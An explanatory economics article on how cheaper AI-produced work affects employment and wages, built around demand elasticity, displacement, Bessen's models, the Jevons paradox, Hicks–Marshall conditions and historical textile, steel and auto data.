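# Demand elasticity and displacement: what cheaper AI work does to employment and wages

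## Two explanations of what cheaper AI work does to jobs

Artificial intelligence makes some kinds of work cheaper to produce, and economists have two main explanations of how this affects the people who do that work. Buyers may respond to the lower price by ordering so much more that employment grows. Or they may order about as much as before, so that fewer people produce it.

Drafting contracts for small businesses shows how either can happen. Suppose 100 lawyers each draft ten contracts a week, AI then lets each of them draft twenty, and competition halves the price. If the lower price brings in 1,400 orders a week, 70 lawyers can fill them and 30 lose their work. If it brings in 2,800, because firms that used to copy a template now pay for a proper contract, the trade needs 140 lawyers. The outcome depends on how many contracts people want at half the price, which is hard to know in advance.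 Fortune (2026) raised the same doubt about legal memos, financial models and consulting decks, where a lower price might bring out dormant demand, or providers might already have been meeting most of the demand.

A *task* is a single piece of work, such as checking a clause against a statute, and a *job* is the bundle of tasks that one person performs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) gives an example: "Reading a scan is a task. Radiology is a job." *Displacement* is the fall in demand for human labour when a machine takes over tasks that people did. The *scale effect* is the rise in demand for labour that comes from selling more output at a lower price. Which is larger depends heavily on the *price elasticity of demand* (ε), the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Demand is elastic when ε is above 1 and inelastic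 when it is below 1.

Much of the public debate uses a different measure, *exposure*, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can perform or speed up. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) describes the common method, in which researchers split a job into tasks and count those that AI could speed up by 50 per cent or more. A 2023 OpenAI paper used this method and found that 19 per cent of jobs had at least half of their tasks exposed. Exposure does not measure demand, so the lawyers in the example are equally exposed whether 70 or 140 of them end up with work.

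### The one-input model

The economist James Bessen set the two effects against each other in a very small model. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from an industry in which labour is the only cost. Output q equals output per worker A times the number of workers L:

q = A · L

Competition keeps the price p equal to the cost of production. A worker who earns the wage w and makes A units costs w/A per unit, so

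p = w / A

Buyers take the quantity D(p) at that price. Setting this equal to output gives employment:

L = D(p) / A

Now raise A by one per cent. The price falls by one per cent, so buyers take ε per cent more, while each unit needs one per cent less labour. Employment therefore changes by (ε − 1) per cent. For larger changes the effect compounds: if ε stays constant, a doubling of output per worker multiplies employment by 2 to the power (ε − 1). Applied to the 100 lawyers, with the price halved each time, the formula gives:

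| ε | Contracts sold per week | Lawyers employed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | +41% |

The break-even elasticity, at which the scale effect exactly offsets the labour saved per unit, is 1 here because labour is the only cost. Everything buyers spend therefore goes to wages. At a given wage, employment grows only if total spending on the product grows, and a price cut raises total spending only when the elasticity of demand is above 1.

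In a shorter account of the same work, Bessen adds that demand elasticity determines whether employment grows or shrinks, while productivity growth influences how fast it does so. If so, faster automation alone would not turn a growing occupation into a shrinking one, or the reverse.

The model assumes that firms pass their savings on to customers. If law firms kept their old prices, they would sell the same quantity of work and only displacement would remain. The model also holds the wage fixed, because Bessen assumes an industry too small to affect the wider labour market. It leaves out the cost of software and offices, and including it generally means that the break-even elasticity is no longer 1. The largest omission for AI is technology that replaces workers completely, since A covers only technology that makes them more productive. Bessen expressly separates the two and considered complete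 replacement rare, but he reached that judgement before large language models existed.

### From more coal to more workers

People who expect cheaper AI work to create jobs often cite the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal consumption, though many hoped they would make the country's coal last longer. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise, new capital comes in and the price of iron falls. Buyers then want more iron, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal use per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former level while total coal consumption had grown tenfold, which implies that iron output rose more than thirtyfold.

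Economists returned to the idea during the oil crisis of the 1970s and gave it a milder form, the "rebound effect" (Michigan Public, 2025). A more fuel-efficient car is cheaper to drive, so people drive more. In the one-input model, the rebound equals ε. At ε = 0.5, extra use cancels half of the expected saving. Jevons's claim is the case where ε is greater than 1, so extra use more than cancels the saving.

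Applied to AI, the argument is about labour instead of coal. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who becomes ten times more productive, which makes legal services cheaper, brings in more clients and eventually leads to more lawyers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this the "Jevons employment effect". Jevons himself made the comparison with labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work at first, but that demand for the cheaper product eventually increases employment, and he thought seamstresses had often gained from the sewing machine.

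But Jevons's argument about coal applies to workers only if the additional work still requires them. Every additional ton of iron took coal, however efficient the furnace, whereas an additional contract takes a lawyer only if AI cannot produce it alone. In the same chapter, Jevons expected better engines to push sailing ships into "a subordinate rank", turn the balance against the horse-plough and replace still more hand labour. Demand for transport could soar without helping sailmakers. Whether workers facing AI are in the position of the coal or of the sails depends on the technology, not on the elasticity of demand. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, accordingly apply the paradox to jobs only if demand responds to price and human skill is a necessary complement to the automated tasks.

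In May 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person becomes about ten times as productive. That describes how workers would spend their day, but they would all stay employed only if both conditions held: buyers wanted ten times the output, and AI did not learn to do the last 10 per cent.

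### Two arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

The demand argument is about jobs in the work that became cheaper. A separate argument is that technology creates new kinds of work. At the event where Amodei spoke, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase cited agriculture, electricity and the internet, and said that capitalist society "is very good at recreating jobs". His claim differs from the demand argument because it could be true even if the number of farm workers collapsed, though Lichtenberg presents it as the same argument in blunter terms.

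Buyers may also spend what they save on something else. At ε = 0.5 they buy 41 per cent more contracts at half the price, so their spending on contracts falls by 29 per cent. They can spend that money on dentists or restaurant meals, which supports employment in those industries. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes this kind of recovery, in which productivity gains raise demand for labour in activities that machines have not taken over. Jevons made a similar argument when he conceded that coal use might not grow within a single branch of industry but said that progress there would stimulate activity in others.

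Either mechanism could keep national employment steady while contract lawyers lose their jobs, so a healthy national job market is weak evidence that demand for any particular service is elastic.

### Positions in 2026

Amodei has stressed both explanations at different times. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. A year later he invoked the Jevons paradox. Then in June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, because AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than earlier technologies were. Elon Musk goes further and expects that in a benign AI future "probably none of us will have a job".

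Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has made one of the more specific claims economists have made about displacement. The council had about 35 people when he ran it, and Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He treats what such an office should do in future as a separate question. His estimate holds output fixed, so it measures the labour saved but not how demand would respond. Thirty-five people would still have work if the president wanted three and a half times as much economic advice, which may or may not be plausible.

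Slok and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, are on the other side. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory's July 2026 essay found no material rise in US unemployment from AI and no relative worsening for workers whose tasks people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles. *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also sees "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" but expects an effect on entry-level jobs. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith complains that the tech workers he meets in San Francisco take displacement on faith.

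These observations count against the claim that mass displacement has already happened, but they do little to show that demand is elastic. McCrory's main explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven, so Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's job database. That explanation is about what AI cannot yet do, and it would hold even if nobody bought more contracts.

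Lichtenberg argues that the Jevons mechanism needs time and may break down when a technology moves as fast as Amodei says AI does. This seems to conflict with Bessen's view that productivity growth affects only the pace of employment change. Both views can hold if demand becomes more elastic over time. Clients need a while to discover what they would do with cheap legal work, whereas a firm can dismiss staff within weeks. Employment could then fall before it recovers, and workers who lost their jobs would still have to cover their living costs in the meantime.

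Few economists claim certainty. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and that the risks included large-scale job displacement. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, is quoted in *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) on how hard it is to anticipate what comes next. Bengio and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to a single assumption about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people.

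### Four questions for every case

Employment in a highly exposed occupation can hold steady simply because few producers use the technology yet. Suppose demand for contracts is inelastic, with ε = 0.5, and AI has doubled the speed of drafting for only a tenth of them. Average labour per contract falls by 5 per cent. If the average price falls in step, employment drops by about 2.5 per cent, which is easy to miss among a profession's ordinary fluctuations. With full adoption, it would drop by 29 per cent. Anyone who looked only at exposure and headcount in the early years might well attribute the stable employment to elastic demand.

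Prices and quantities help to tell the two apart, so each occupation and industry faces the same four questions.

| Question | Scale effect larger | Displacement larger | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the price fall? | Yes | Yes, unless producers kept the saving | Barely |
| Did the quantity bought rise by more than enough to offset the labour saved? | Yes | Usually not | No, it followed its earlier trend |
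| Did the extra output need people? | Yes | Only in part, or not at all | There was little extra output |
| What happened to pay? | Steady or rising | Steady or falling | Little change |

A rise in the quantity sold supports the demand argument only if the lower price caused it, because richer or older populations buy more of many services at any price. However elastic demand is, it creates no jobs if software produces all the additional output.

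Wages can move in the opposite direction from employment, so the effect on pay is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues report research in which the outcome depends on which tasks a machine takes over. When it takes over the expert tasks in an occupation, more people qualify for the remaining work, so employment opportunities expand and wages fall. When it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages rise and fewer people hold the job.

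## When lower prices raise employment and wages

Cheaper AI work raises employment only if AI lowers the cost of producing a service, producers pass the saving on to buyers, buyers purchase much more, and producers need people to make the extra output. Displacement, by contrast, begins as soon as producers use fewer people for each unit they sell.

AI may not lower costs by much. If drafting accounts for a fifth of a law firm's costs and AI halves the time it takes, the firm saves 10 per cent before paying for the software and for lawyers to check the drafts. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites benchmarks on which AI still can't reliably complete complex, multi-step legal work, so the checking is unlikely to be cheap. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, which publishes some of those benchmarks.

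The producer may also keep the saving. A firm with few rivals can leave its price unchanged, and a firm in a regulated market may not be free to set its own.

Even at a lower price, buyers may want little more than they already have. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas gives the extreme case of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. Demand for some professional services is nearly as fixed. A company needs one set of audited accounts a year, whatever the auditor charges.

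Finally, AI may fill the additional orders by itself. People are needed only while the work includes bottleneck tasks, which still require a person and without which the automated tasks have little value.

### Two conditions for employment

In the one-input model, wages were the only cost, so the break-even elasticity was 1. Alfred Marshall, and later John Hicks and Joan Robinson, worked out what happens when producers also use other inputs. Economists call the result the Hicks–Marshall theory of derived demand, because firms want workers only for what those workers produce.

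In a simple model, an industry uses two inputs, labour and machines, where "machines" also covers software and offices. Labour's cost share s is the fraction of the industry's costs that goes to these workers. The substitution elasticity σ measures how readily producers replace workers with machines. If machines become one per cent cheaper relative to labour, the ratio of machines to labour rises by σ per cent. Competition keeps the price equal to the unit cost, which is the same at any scale of production, and the industry is too small to affect wages or machine prices.

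Now suppose AI makes each worker one per cent more productive. Employment changes for three reasons:

- Each unit of work takes one per cent less labour time, which lowers employment by one per cent.
- Labour has become cheaper for the work it does, so producers use more of it and fewer machines. This adds (1 − s)σ per cent.
- The unit cost falls by s per cent, the price follows, and buyers take sε per cent more.

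The factor (1 − s) appears in the substitution term because the extra labour takes the place of machines, and the larger labour's share already is, the less there is to replace. Adding the three together, employment changes by (1 − s)σ + sε − 1 per cent, so it rises when

(1 − s)σ + sε > 1

The left side is a weighted average of the two elasticities. When labour is the only cost, s equals 1 and the condition reduces to ε > 1, as in the one-input model.

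The sums come out differently if AI is a cheaper machine that producers use beside their workers. Let the machine's price fall by one per cent. The unit cost falls by (1 − s) per cent, so buyers take (1 − s)ε per cent more. But producers also replace some labour with the cheaper machine, which costs (1 − s)σ per cent of employment. The net change is (1 − s)(ε − σ) per cent, and employment rises when

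ε > σ

Easy substitution therefore helps workers whom AI makes more productive and hurts workers who compete with a cheaper machine. With s = 0.4, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, a one per cent gain in workers' productivity raises employment by 0.8 per cent, while a one per cent fall in the machine's price lowers employment by 0.3 per cent. Buyers respond equally to lower prices in both cases. A lawyer who uses AI to get through more files resembles the first case, and a drafting service that a firm buys instead of hiring a junior resembles the second. Most uses of AI probably mix the two, so it is hard to say in advance which condition applies.

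*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market that partly resembles the cheaper-machine case. AI workers compete with people for positions, and firms expand if demand allows. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at a demand elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 at 8. AI does about a third of the work at each elasticity, but when demand is highly elastic, firms put it into new positions and keep their existing staff. Demand is elastic in the textbook sense at 1.5, yet people still lose jobs. More of that loss comes from hiring that never happens (13.0 jobs out of 21.6) than from layoffs. Because these results come from a simulation, they illustrate the logic but don't show how elastic demand is in any real industry.

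Both conditions also describe only a single industry. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) models developing countries. In the model, cheaper imported AI makes formal firms more productive, so they invest more, and the additional capital raises demand for both AI and workers. The scale effect can then exceed the substitution effect even when AI is a moderate substitute for formal workers. So ε > σ is a reasonable guide for one occupation but too strict for a whole economy that is investing heavily.

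### How elastic demand has to be

Large savings in labour call for a direct calculation. Suppose a service costs 100 to produce, of which 40 is labour. AI halves the labour in each unit, while every other input per unit stays the same. The cost falls to 80. If the whole saving reaches buyers, the price falls by 20 per cent, and the industry has to sell twice as much to keep everyone in work. With a constant elasticity, sales grow by a factor of 0.8 to the power −ε, so the break-even elasticity solves

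0.8^(−ε) = 2, which gives ε = ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1

With an elasticity of 1.5, sales would rise by 40 per cent, but employment would still fall by 30 per cent.

The condition for small changes gives a lower figure. Other inputs per unit are fixed, so σ is zero and the condition becomes sε > 1, or ε > 2.5. The two figures differ because labour's share of the cost shrinks as AI saves labour, here from 40 to 25 per cent, so each further 1 per cent cut in labour per unit lowers the price by a smaller percentage.

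If producers pass on only half of the saving, the price falls by 10 per cent and the break-even elasticity rises to about 6.6. The same calculation for other cost shares gives:

| Labour's share of cost | Break-even ε, whole saving passed on | Break-even ε, half passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 13.5 |

The relevant share of costs is the wages of the workers whose labour AI saves, which may be much smaller than the industry's whole wage bill. Junior lawyers might account for 20 per cent of a firm's costs even if all salaries come to 80 per cent. Halving the work they do on each case then lowers the price by a tenth at most, but the firm would need twice as many cases to keep them all busy, which would be an extraordinary response to such a small price cut. Marshall noted that having a small share of costs can also help workers,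 because a group that producers can't easily replace can win a large pay rise with little effect on the price of the product.

### When producers keep the saving

Theory predicts a pass-through of one half in one standard case, a monopolist with a constant unit cost and a straight-line demand curve. The monopolist charges a price halfway between its cost and the lowest price at which nobody would buy, so if its cost falls by 20, it lowers its price by 10.

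Market power doesn't always have this effect. If ε is constant, the monopolist charges ε/(ε − 1) times its cost. The price is higher than it would be under competition, but a 20 per cent fall in cost still lowers it by 20 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues describe a less obvious way that a cost saving can fail to reach clients. The most price-sensitive clients may take their work elsewhere or do it themselves with AI, leaving the firm with clients who are less sensitive to price. The firm's most profitable markup then rises. Suppose the elasticity of demand among its clients falls from 3 to 2. Under the markup formula, its price rises from 1.5 times cost to 2 times cost. If AI has cut the cost from 100 to 80, the price still rises from 150 to 160.

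Figures from the legal market are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest US law firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025 while billable hours were nearly flat, so clients paid considerably more per hour. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, and firms with lower revenue per lawyer reported using AI more. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, since large firms raise their rates in most years. But they do show that prices at the top of the market didn't fall in 2025, and a fall in price is the first thing we should observe if the demand argument holds.

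Regulated prices can keep the entire saving from reaching buyers. If a government or an insurer sets the fee for a service, a provider that needs half the labour still charges the same fee until someone revises it, so buyers have no price cut to respond to, however elastic their demand. Even when the fee an insurer pays does fall, a patient who pays a small fixed charge won't notice. Providers can still attract more business by spending the saving on shorter waits or longer opening hours, which can raise demand much as a lower price would.

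### Automation that barely pays

Most recent research on automation starts from a framework developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In it, production consists of many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which affects the demand for labour in two ways. The *displacement effect* is that workers lose their share of the value created in that task. The *productivity effect* is that production becomes cheaper, so output expands and demand for people in the remaining tasks rises. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) summarises this literature and notes that the net effect can be to raise or lower wages.

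Displacement depends on how much work the machine takes over, while the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the people who did that work. Suppose one unit of a service costs 100 to produce, all of it wages, and 40 of that pays for a task that a machine can now do. Whatever the machine costs, labour per unit falls by 40 per cent, so unit sales have to grow by two thirds to keep employment level.

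| Cost of the machine doing the task | Fall in price | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2% | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 36% | 1.1 |

At a cost of 38, the machine is just cheap enough for a firm to adopt. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technology "so-so". It is the worst case for labour because it causes the full displacement but almost none of the growth in demand that would offset it. Self-service checkouts look like a good example. The shop saves a cashier's wage, the customer does the scanning, and the groceries cost about the same.

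Workers in the remaining tasks should therefore prefer AI that does a task very well to AI that does it barely well enough, provided both take over the same tasks. But the better AI may well take over more tasks, since a model that can do the task for 4 can probably also do some of the work in the other 60.

### Wages when workers can change occupation

The calculations so far hold wages fixed. If demand for an occupation rises and new workers can't easily enter it, some of the increase shows up as higher pay instead of more jobs. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, combine both responses in one formula. They add the reallocation elasticity κ, which measures how easily workers move between occupations when relative pay changes, and they write ψ for what appears here as ε. Comparing one occupation with another,

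change in relative wage = (σ − ε) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative unit cost

with both changes in logarithms, which for small changes are close to percentages.

The formula comes from setting the demand for an occupation's workers equal to their supply. Let P be the unit cost of the occupation's output, which competition makes equal to its price, and w its wage, both relative to other occupations. Buyers' spending on the output moves with P^(1−ε), and labour's share of that spending moves with (w/P)^(1−σ). Multiplying these shows that spending on the occupation's workers moves with w^(1−σ) · P^(σ−ε). On the supply side, workers move to better-paid occupations, so the occupation's share of all earnings moves with w^κ. Setting demand equal to supply gives w^(σ+κ−1) = P^(σ−ε), and taking logarithms gives the formula.

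For σ = κ = 2, the denominator is 3. Suppose AI lowers an occupation's unit cost by 10 per cent relative to other occupations:

| ε | Multiplier on cost | Relative wage | Relative employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/3 | −3.5% | −6.8% |
| 2 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | −1/3 | +3.6% | +7.3% |

When costs fall, wages fall too at ε = 1, but they rise at ε = 3 because buyers respond strongly enough to the lower prices. The effect on wages changes sign at ε = σ, as in the Hicks–Marshall condition for a cheaper machine. Carpena and Galle credit the comparison of ε with σ to Hicks and Robinson. Employment moves κ times as much as the wage, so its changes are about twice as large here.

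The denominator determines how unequal the results are. If workers could move freely, κ would be very large and relative wages would hardly change, because people would leave the shrinking occupation until pay evened out. Using US data for 2000 to 2007, Carpena and Galle estimate that κ for moves between routine and non-routine occupations is about 5.4 for workers under 33 and 1.4 for workers over 46. With σ = 2 and ε = 1, the 10 per cent fall in relative cost would lower relative wages by 1.6 per cent if everyone were as mobile as the younger group and by 4.3 per cent if everyone were as mobile as the older group. The estimate for younger workers is imprecise, with a standard error above 2, but it is plausible that they are more mobile.

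A lower relative wage doesn't necessarily mean a lower standard of living, because cheaper services raise everyone's purchasing power. But in one of Carpena and Galle's simulations, real wages in an occupation fall once σ reaches about 2. The simulation makes machines 10 per cent more productive in that occupation, which receives a tenth of all spending, and sets ε at 1.34.

### What the model gives for language models

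Carpena and Galle also calibrate the model for language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use ε = 1.34 for every occupation, taken from an earlier study of capital equipment, and cite 1.78 from a related study as support. They let σ vary between 0.9 and 3 across nine broad occupations, depending on how people use Claude in each. It is higher in occupations whose users mostly hand over whole tasks than in those whose users mostly work through tasks with the model. They take the productivity gain from an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group finished tasks 25.1 per cent faster with OpenAI's GPT-4, and scale it to each occupation's exposure.

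Real wages rise in all nine occupations. The smallest gains go to scientific technicians (3.5 per cent) and administrative services (about 3.6 per cent), and the largest to mechanics and transport workers (4.8 per cent). Technicians gain less than administrative staff despite being less exposed, because Carpena and Galle's method gives them a higher σ (2.51 against 2.1). Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 per cent, while that of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5 per cent.

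An extended version of the model also lets unemployment and working hours change. In this version, average real income rises by about 8.8 per cent. Roughly half of the gain comes from higher hourly pay, and the rest from more people working and longer hours. People who didn't finish high school gain 9.3 per cent, about 0.7 percentage points more than those with postgraduate degrees, because many of them do manual work that language models barely affect.

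I would not put much weight on the exact figures, or even on the ranking of occupations.

 

Carpena and Galle acknowledge that no one has directly estimated σ for language models, and they chose its range partly to fit early evidence of job losses in exposed occupations. With ε at 1.34 and σ above 2 for technicians and administrative staff, these groups almost certainly fall behind under the formula. If ε were 3, they would pull ahead. The estimate of the productivity gain is also out of date, because it comes from a 2023 AI model and later models can do far more of a consultant's work.

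### Whether AI takes the expert tasks

In Carpena and Galle's model, pay and employment move in the same direction because AI changes employers' demand for an occupation's workers. Autor and Thompson instead look at how many people are able to do the work. Each worker in an occupation has to perform all the tasks that machines don't, so automating the expert tasks lets more people in and lowers pay, while automating the simple ones does the opposite.

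Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking prices and kept the counting and stocking.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
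| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and matched them to pay and employment in 303 occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing. When occupations lost inexpert tasks, their relative wages tended to rise and their employment tended to fall. The reverse tended to happen when they lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Thompson gave the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets used to set them apart. Satellite navigation made that knowledge far less valuable and opened the work to many more people.

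Autor and Thompson's result also depends on demand elasticity, since their model assumes that ε is above 1. They concede in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because clerks became productive enough to meet all the demand for bookkeeping. Rising pay seems to count against this explanation, but average pay can also rise because the lowest-paid clerks have left. The growth of warehousing probably explains some of the increase in the number of stock clerks. The pattern across 303 occupations is better evidence than either example, though it comes from an era of conventional computers.

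Early evidence on language models is consistent with this. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. It found that wages rose slightly in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and model it alongside automation and ordinary productivity gains. In their projections, the occupations that gain the most employment are often those whose relative wages fall the most, because simplification lets in workers who previously lacked the skills. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 per cent. When they add the cost of learning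 to use AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3 per cent, but the wage ratio still falls by 15 per cent.

### Winners and losers in the same job

Even an accurate forecast for an occupation can be wrong for most people in it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, start from the fact that people in the same job are good at different parts of it. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on the others. Leaving aside what happens to the occupation as a whole, a worker's logarithmic wage changes by

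share of time on the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

where the average gives more weight to the tasks that take more time.

AI can move the wages of two workers with the same job title and the same exposure in opposite directions. For example, two lawyers each spend 40 per cent of their time reviewing documents and the rest with clients. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses for wages, one has a skill of 1.2 in document review and 0.8 with clients, and the other has the reverse. If AI takes over document review, the first lawyer's wage changes by 0.4 × (0.8 − 1.2) = −0.16, a loss of about 15 per cent, while the second lawyer's wage rises by about 17 per cent.

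Freund and Mann used a long-running US survey of people's jobs and wages to estimate how such skills vary across workers. They sorted about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types and simulated language models taking over the most exposed types, mainly information processing. In the simulation, people in office and administrative jobs who had specialised in that work left those jobs and took pay cuts. Their colleagues who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these jobs from outside, because the work they were bad at was no longer part of the job. The 2025 model holds the prices of occupations' output fixed, so none of these gains and losses come from a scale effect.

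Freund and Mann (2026) let those prices adjust in a later version. They find that moderate exposure raises wages on average while high exposure lowers them, and that social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less so. In this version, some of the largest losses fall on people who stay in highly exposed jobs, because the other jobs that would suit them have lost value too. The scenario assumes AI is only just good enough for firms to automate the tasks, which is close to the so-so case. AI that did the same tasks better would therefore lead to higher wages than projected.

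### What anyone knows about the elasticities

Few direct estimates of ε exist for services that AI affects. The values of 1.34 and 1.78 that Carpena and Galle rely on come from studies of computers and other equipment, and they describe how spending shifts between broad occupations. A single figure for all occupations also doesn't show the difference between a service that clients would buy much more of at a lower price, such as legal advice for small firms, and one that they need once a year.

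Anthropic (2025) estimates how demand for AI itself responds to cost. Among businesses that use Claude through its programming interface, a task that costs 1 per cent more to run has 0.29 per cent less use, after controlling for the type of task. A 10 per cent cut in cost would raise use by only about 3 per cent. Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary, and without the controls, costlier tasks have more use.

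We might learn something from the 0.29 estimate about how readily businesses substitute AI for other inputs, but almost nothing about the elasticity of demand for the services that Claude helps to produce. By the Hicks–Marshall logic, demand for an input depends on both σ and ε, and σ dominates when the input is a small part of total cost. If running Claude accounts for 2 per cent of the cost of a legal memo, making it 10 per cent cheaper lowers the cost of the memo by 0.2 per cent. No client would notice that, so the estimate provides almost no evidence of how many more memos clients would order at half the price.

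OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* assesses more than 900 occupations, covering 99.7 per cent of US employment, on exposure to AI, the need for a human, and demand elasticity. This is better than assessing exposure alone. However, OpenAI checked the combined measure against ChatGPT usage, which shows where people have adopted AI but not how their customers respond to lower prices.

Imas treats demand elasticity and the number of tasks in a job as the two variables that decide whether exposed workers gain or lose. The Argument reports that in 2026 he called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. For the demand argument, the most useful data would be the prices clients pay and the quantities they buy, for services specific enough that researchers can compare a contract drafted today with one drafted in 2022.

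## Cotton, steel and cars: employment rose, then fell

There are no long records of prices and quantities for AI services, but there are for a few older industries. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) assembled them for US cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles, with estimates starting in 1810, 1860 and 1910 respectively. He measured output in yards of cloth (including synthetic cloth from 1930), tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He calculated consumption per person by adding net imports to output and dividing by population, and labour productivity by dividing output by hours worked.

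In all three industries, employment grew for decades while productivity rose, then shrank while productivity kept rising. Output per worker in cotton rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making the cloth Americans bought took more than three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the start. In 1958 the mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and steelworks employed over 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steelworks 100,000. Faster automation doesn't explain why cotton employment began to fall, because productivity in cotton grew by about 3 per cent a year both before 1900 and over the whole period to 1995.

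Prices fell roughly as the one-input model predicts. In textiles, Bessen found a correlation of 0.98 between productivity and the ratio of wages to prices. The correlation was the same in steel until 1974, when energy and materials became expensive. The break-even elasticity of 1 is therefore a fair approximation here, even though mills also had to buy raw cotton.

### Why demand stops responding to price

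Bessen attributes the turn to saturation, the stage at which buyers have most of what they want. In the early nineteenth century, Bessen notes, the average adult had one set of clothing. By the mid-twentieth century, most people had full closets, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth.

His model builds on an idea from Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that cheaper stone would find new uses, such as paving roads. Suppose a buyer has many possible uses for cloth, each worth a certain amount to her. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal and curtains rather less. She buys cloth for every use that is worth more than the price p. If F(p) is the share of uses worth less than p, she buys

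D(p) = 1 − F(p)

where 1 means enough cloth for every use. Writing f(p) for the density of uses worth almost exactly p, the elasticity of demand is

ε = p · f(p) / (1 − F(p))

The ratio f(p)/(1 − F(p)) divides the uses that a small price cut adds by the uses the buyer already buys for. At a high price she buys for very few uses, so adding a handful is a large proportional increase. At a low price she already buys for nearly all of them, and a one per cent cut is such a small sum that it adds very few more, so ε approaches zero.

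Bessen proves that if values follow a normal, lognormal, exponential or uniform distribution, ε is above 1 at prices higher than some threshold and below 1 at lower prices. The exponential case is the simplest, because ε equals the price divided by the average value of a use. With an average value of 10, a fixed wage and a price that halves at each step, the model gives:

| Price | ε | Share of uses bought for | Employment (first row = 100) |
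|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 2% | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 14% | 369 |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 502 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 61% | 414 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 78% | 266 |

Sales rise at every step, but employment peaks at ε = 1 and then falls.

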